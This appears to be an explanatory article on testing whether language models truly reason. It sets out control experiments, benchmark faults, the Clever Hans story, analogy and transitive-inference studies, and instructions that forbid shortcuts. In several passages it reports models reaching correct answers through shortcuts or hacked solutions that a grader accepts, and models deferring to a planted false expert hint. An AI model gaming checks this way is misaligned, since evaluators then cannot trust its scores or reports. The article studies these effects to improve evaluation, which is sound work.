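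None of this shows that the models derived their answers. On the first four benchmarks, the experts reviewed only answers that the grader rejected, so their review could raise the score but not lower it. A lucky guess or a remembered formula that the grader accepted still counts as a success. The models could also use tools on some of the benchmarks, and the experts graded only the final answers.

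In physics, though, faulty tests seem to distort scores more than shortcuts do. Ren and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard physics problems, and removing hacked solutions lowered average accuracy only from 28.1% to 26.7%. In the mathematics study, it fell from 52.8% to 41.8%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems and mostly different models.

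Faulty questions could explain part of the 37.4% shortcut rate on Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of their sampled problems were faulty, whereas the physicists who reviewed the HLE-Physics questions found faults in at least 43% of them. Ren and colleagues' experts were judging how models had solved the problems and may not have looked for faults as carefully. A model given an impossible problem may try odd steps that look like a shortcut, and Ren and colleagues report two cases in which this misled their judge.

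Even when the question and grader are sound, a wrong final answer can hide correct reasoning. One HLE-Physics question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which physicists use in calculations with diagrams of particle interactions. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves and got no credit.

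## Which controls expose a false positive, and when do they mislead?

A control exposes a false positive when the tester removes one suspected cause of a success and the success disappears. It misleads when the tester also makes the task harder or removes something the task needs, because a model that has the ability being tested may then fail too. When Ren and colleagues gave three models their strictest instruction against shortcuts on hard science problems, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. About 3.4 of those points came from losing correct answers reached without a shortcut.

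Researchers who study animals and infants face both risks, because their subjects can't explain how they solved a problem. Several groups have begun to apply methods from this research to language models.

### A control for each route to a false positive

| How a success can arise without the ability | Control | Result that counts for the ability | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
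| The tester kept the best of many prompts | Fix the prompt, then score it on held-out items | The score stays well above chance | The score falls to chance |
| The exemplars contain the solution | Use exemplars of another task and state the rules separately | The model still solves the problems | The model fails or repeats the exemplars' plan |
| The length or layout of the exemplars' reasoning helps, whatever it says | Replace the reasoning with placebo text of the same length and layout | The score falls | The score stays the same |
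| Oracle labels decide when the model stops | Have the model review every answer, without labels | Reviewed answers are more accurate than first answers | Reviewed answers are no more accurate |
| One method gets more attempts than another | Give both the same number of attempts | The method keeps its lead | The lead disappears |
| The wording of the options gives the answer away | Remove the question and leave the options | The score falls to chance | The score stays above chance |
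| The model knows this problem or one like it | Change a detail that changes the answer, or write fresh items | The model gives the new answer | The model gives the familiar answer |
| The questioner steers the model | Use a questioner who does not know the answer | The model does as well as before | The model does much worse |

Three of these controls have been used in published studies. Verma and colleagues tested ReAct with placebo thoughts, Huang and colleagues had models review their answers without oracle labels, and Ullman altered false-belief stories. For a shortlist of prompts, SIREN serves the same purpose as held-out items.

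When a control uses placebo text or removes the question, a drop in the score counts in the model's favor. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research that removed part of the question in natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first. The control hides the first sentence. If a model still beats chance, the second sentence must contain clues to the answer. But this doesn't prove that the model ignores the first sentence when it can see it.

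Each control removes only one possible cause of a false positive, and the tester may pick the wrong one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tells the story of the horse Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post on her blog aiguide. Sceptics suspected Hans's trainer of giving him the answers, but Hans could perform without the trainer, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Sending the trainer away had not removed the cue, because anyone who knew the answer could supply it.

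Removing one cue can also create another. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles from animal research for testing language models. The draft submitted for review describes an experiment on whether macaques can judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more area, so a monkey could succeed by comparing areas. When the researchers kept the total area constant, pictures with more shapes had smaller ones, so a monkey could compare sizes instead. They eventually used seven sets of pictures to rule out such shortcuts.

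### Can a defender always blame the prompt?

A model that fails a control may only have had a bad prompt. If this reply is always available, controls prove nothing, and the argument can go on forever:

1. A model passes a test.
2. A sceptic removes a suspected cue, and the model fails.
3. A defender says that the altered test needed a different prompt, and finds one with which the model passes.
4. The sceptic suspects that the new prompt contains a cue, and designs another control.

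In her aiguide essay, Mitchell recounts a similar argument among psychologists about babies. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants usually reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they varied the bouncing, infants preferred whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, they chose the two puppets equally often. In 2015, the original study's first author replied that other changes in the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. Then 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and in 2024 reported no significant preference for the helper.

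A similar dispute about language models concerns analogies between strings of letters. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *pqrs* should become *pqrt*, because the last letter moves one place forward. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 solved a range of analogy problems about as well as people. Two other groups suspected that it relied on similar problems in its training data, so they shuffled the alphabet. In the order *x y l k w b f z t n*, if *xylk* becomes *xylw*, then *bfzt* should become *bfzn*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with the new order.

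Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting. The solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. When GPT-4 wrote and ran code to find the positions, it did about as well as people, but it did significantly worse without code.

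This reply is much better than a general complaint about the prompt, because Webb and colleagues named a specific obstacle, removed it and found that the model improved. Their result makes it implausible that GPT-4 could solve only analogies like those in its training data. It doesn't show that counting was the only problem, because the two versions of GPT-4 were tested under different conditions.

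### What stops the regress

A tester should put equal effort into finding prompts for the original and altered tests. If the tester chooses the best of many prompts by their scores on the original items and then uses it on the altered ones, the winner's curse inflates only the original score. In the earlier example of 50 prompts and 100 items, accuracy would seem to fall by about 11 points even if the alteration made no difference. To avoid this, the tester can choose one prompt by its score on a mix of original and altered items, then test it on held-out items of both kinds.

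Equal effort also means the same tools, retries and opportunity to reason. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it could not run code. When it could, it usually wrote out its reasoning first, and if it refused to answer, they reran it until it did. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning or the extra runs. Testing GPT-4 with and without code, and in each case with and without written reasoning, would separate the effects of the two. They also tested GPT-4 with code on only 120 problems, so its overall score has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points.

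Ideally, a control changes only the cue, but any change to a prompt can affect the answer. A tester can measure this side effect by making a different change of about the same size that leaves the cue intact. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original test, 70% without an irrelevant sentence, and 50% without a sentence of the same length that contains the cue. The cue then accounts for about 20 points of the 30-point drop.

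*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to study whether models draw on the real causes of their answers when they explain them. The experiments gave models a hint that named a wrong option, looked for an internal pattern that encoded the hint, and changed that pattern. In the most promising case, the change had the largest effect in the study. But a control pattern, found by the same procedure after scrambling the hint labels, produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of it didn't depend on the hint's content. The study concerns explanations rather than reasoning ability, but subtracting the control's effect works for both.

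A human baseline on the altered items helps show whether the alteration made them harder in general. If a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 60% and people's falls from 90% to 80%, general difficulty could explain about 10 of the model's 25 lost points. Mitchell reports that, in tests with Martha Lewis, people did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

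They could still have been harder for language models for reasons unrelated to analogy, as Webb and colleagues argued about counting. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives another example. A model receives text in chunks that may not line up with the digits of a long number, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 difficult in a way that it isn't for people. Accuracy improves greatly when testers reduce this mismatch. A human baseline can't detect obstacles that affect only the model, so testers have to look for them separately.

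Defenders and sceptics should also state in advance which results would count against them. Suppose that a model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing a control with any one prompt. If a defender tries 20 prompts with independent results, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A sceptic can make the same mistake by running 20 independent controls, each of which a capable model has a 5% chance of failing by accident. The chance of at least one failure is again about 64%.

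To guard against false positives, Eftekharizadeh fixes each method and decision rule before looking at the test data, and analyses that data only once. If researchers try one method after another until one succeeds, Eftekharizadeh treats the whole sequence as a search and does not count the final success as evidence. A failed control means only that the ability is "not established", since the model might have it in a form that the control did not detect.

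These precautions can't prove that no better prompt exists. But if a model fails under a fair control, anyone who still defends its reasoning ability needs a specific explanation that predicts when it will succeed. Without one, no result could disprove the claim that some untried prompt would work, and the claim gives no reason to expect the model to succeed on the next problem.

### When a control removes too much

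Ren and colleagues tested four instructions against shortcuts on 1,008 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four let a model abstain if it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table shows the percentages of right answers, right answers without a shortcut, and abstentions.

| Instruction | Right answers | Right answers without a shortcut | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
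| None | 41.5 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| Avoid a list of shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Prove that the answer must be right | 37.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Derive the answer, but search exhaustively if the problem calls for it | 39.8 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Name a method first, use only that method and label every guess | 33.3 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

The three milder instructions removed some shortcut answers and left the share of sound ones almost unchanged. The strictest one also suppressed sound answers, probably because of its wording. It required the model to commit to a method before starting, so a model that chose badly had to give up or break the rules. The model also had to withhold its answer if any key step was a guess, which might lead a cautious model to abstain on a problem it had solved.

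In their introduction, Ren and colleagues report a larger effect for a hard set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and sound answers (right answers reached without a shortcut) fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. These figures don't match their detailed results for mathematics, where the strictest instruction reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 44.0% and sound answers only from 41.8% to 40.6%. The instruction therefore reduced sound answers by either 6 points or about 1, depending on which figures are right.

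The overshoot is clearest in physics, where shortcuts accounted for only 1.4 points of the original accuracy, but the strictest instruction lowered the share of sound answers by 5.8 points, from 26.7% to 20.9%. That instruction also lowered Claude Opus 4.7's share of sound answers across all subjects from 41.2% to 33.0%, whereas the simple list of banned shortcuts raised it to 44.3%.

Ren and colleagues argue that banning shortcuts should have produced more sound answers if the models could have solved these problems properly. Because the overall share of sound answers stayed flat, they conclude that the models had little hidden ability to recover. But the results varied by subject. With the instruction that allowed exhaustive search, the share rose by 2.8 points in mathematics and 2.2 in chemistry, and fell by 3.8 in physics. The models may have replaced some shortcuts with derivations while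 abstaining on other problems that they could have solved. On easier problems from competition mathematics, asking for proof raised the share of sound answers from 51.9% to 56.2%.

Altered test items can mislead if the changes also make them harder or ambiguous. The draft of *Position* tests GPT-4o on transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C after being told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. The table shows the model's accuracy as the researchers removed familiar words and then the statement of the relationship.

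| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals in their real order of size | 97% |
| Random strings in a stated order | 92% |
| Animals in the reverse of their real order | 78% |
| Pairs of words, with feedback on which word to choose | 40% |

The random strings are a good control because the model can't use facts about animals from its training. It still got 92% right. The reversed animals are a less fair control because the prompt contradicts the animals' real sizes. People also reason less accurately from statements they know to be false. A lower score with reversed animals shows that what the model learned in training interferes with its reasoning, but not that it can't make transitive inferences.

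In the last test, the researchers removed information that the task needed. They arranged seven words in a hidden order and repeatedly showed GPT-4o neighbouring pairs, telling it whether it had chosen the correct word. It learned each pair within three to five tries, but did no better than chance on pairs it had not seen together. Nothing in the feedback stated that the words formed a single order, so a model could reasonably have memorised each pair as a separate fact. The result suggests that GPT-4o did not infer the order on its own, which is a limitation. The draft concludes that the model lacks a generalisable ability to make transitive inferences, but the 92% result shows that it could make them reliably with unfamiliar items when the prompt stated the relationship.

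Ambiguous items can also make a model look worse than it is. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers on the altered alphabets followed another valid rule. They cite 39% as the equivalent share of people's wrong answers in the study by Lewis and Mitchell. A scoring key that accepts only one rule counts these answers as failures.

Animal researchers have made similar mistakes. In one test, a researcher hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so early researchers concluded that dogs did not understand that hidden objects continue to exist. As Voudouris and colleagues recount, later research found that the dogs had been following the container. Other tests suggest that dogs do understand this.

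### Absent, narrower or merely helped

A fair control can support any of three conclusions: the model lacks the ability, its ability is narrower than claimed, or it has the ability and didn't need the cue.

The absence of an ability is the hardest conclusion to establish. The case against Clever Hans was unusually good because Pfungst identified a cue that could account for Hans's successes and showed that he failed without it. Hans could read the answer from Pfungst's face even when Pfungst tried to suppress his expressions. If a model fails a control and no such cue has been found, the control itself may be at fault, so it is safer to call the ability "not established" than absent.

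An ability can be narrower than claimed even when the score is high. The draft of *Position* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then chose its match more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular pictures instead of a general rule about matching. Pigeons memorised the answers when researchers trained them with 24 pictures, but learned a general rule when the set grew to as many as 768.

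*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. The study used ConceptARC, 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the colours as numbers, while people saw pictures. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles with medium reasoning effort, and people solved 73.0%.

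Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words. According to Mitchell, one of the researchers, models that produced the right grid stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. If the 70% also applied to o3 on its own, people would be ahead again, with 66% of all the puzzles solved using the intended rule, against about 54% for o3.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the least common colour codes, sorting them by number and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and happened to give the right answer, but it would probably fail on another row because the numbers were only labels for the colours.

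A model's stated rule is indirect evidence of how it found its answer, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed the rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked. A more direct test would be to give the model a new row where the middle colour and the second smallest number differ.

Showing the models pictures instead of numbers prevents them from using rules based on numerical order. o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, and Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better. But this control lowers accuracy too much, because the models often misjudged the size of the grid, while many of the rules they stated were still the intended ones. When o3 could write Python code to analyse the picture, its accuracy rose to 29.2%. These 2025 models therefore understood the concepts better than their scores with pictures suggest, but less well than their scores with numbers suggest.

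The *Position* draft suggests a cautious way to report a success whose cause is unknown. Biologists say that meerkats "functionally" teach their pups to hunt by bringing them injured prey, without claiming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. Similarly, a tester could say that a model has a "functional" theory of mind if it passes the tests by unknown means.

If a model does about as well without a cue as with it, the model probably didn't need the cue. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning problems with random names as with ordinary ones, so it hardly needed the meanings of the words. But an unchanged score can also mean that the model used another cue instead. Hans performed without his trainer because other people gave him the same signals. It is therefore safer to remove suspected cues together as well as one at a time.

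A model may also follow a misleading cue on a question it could have answered correctly without one. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. This shows that the models deferred to the supposed expert, but they may still have been able to answer correctly alone, just as a person who can do a sum may defer to someone who seems to know better. To find out, the tester has to check each model's answers to the same questions without the hint.
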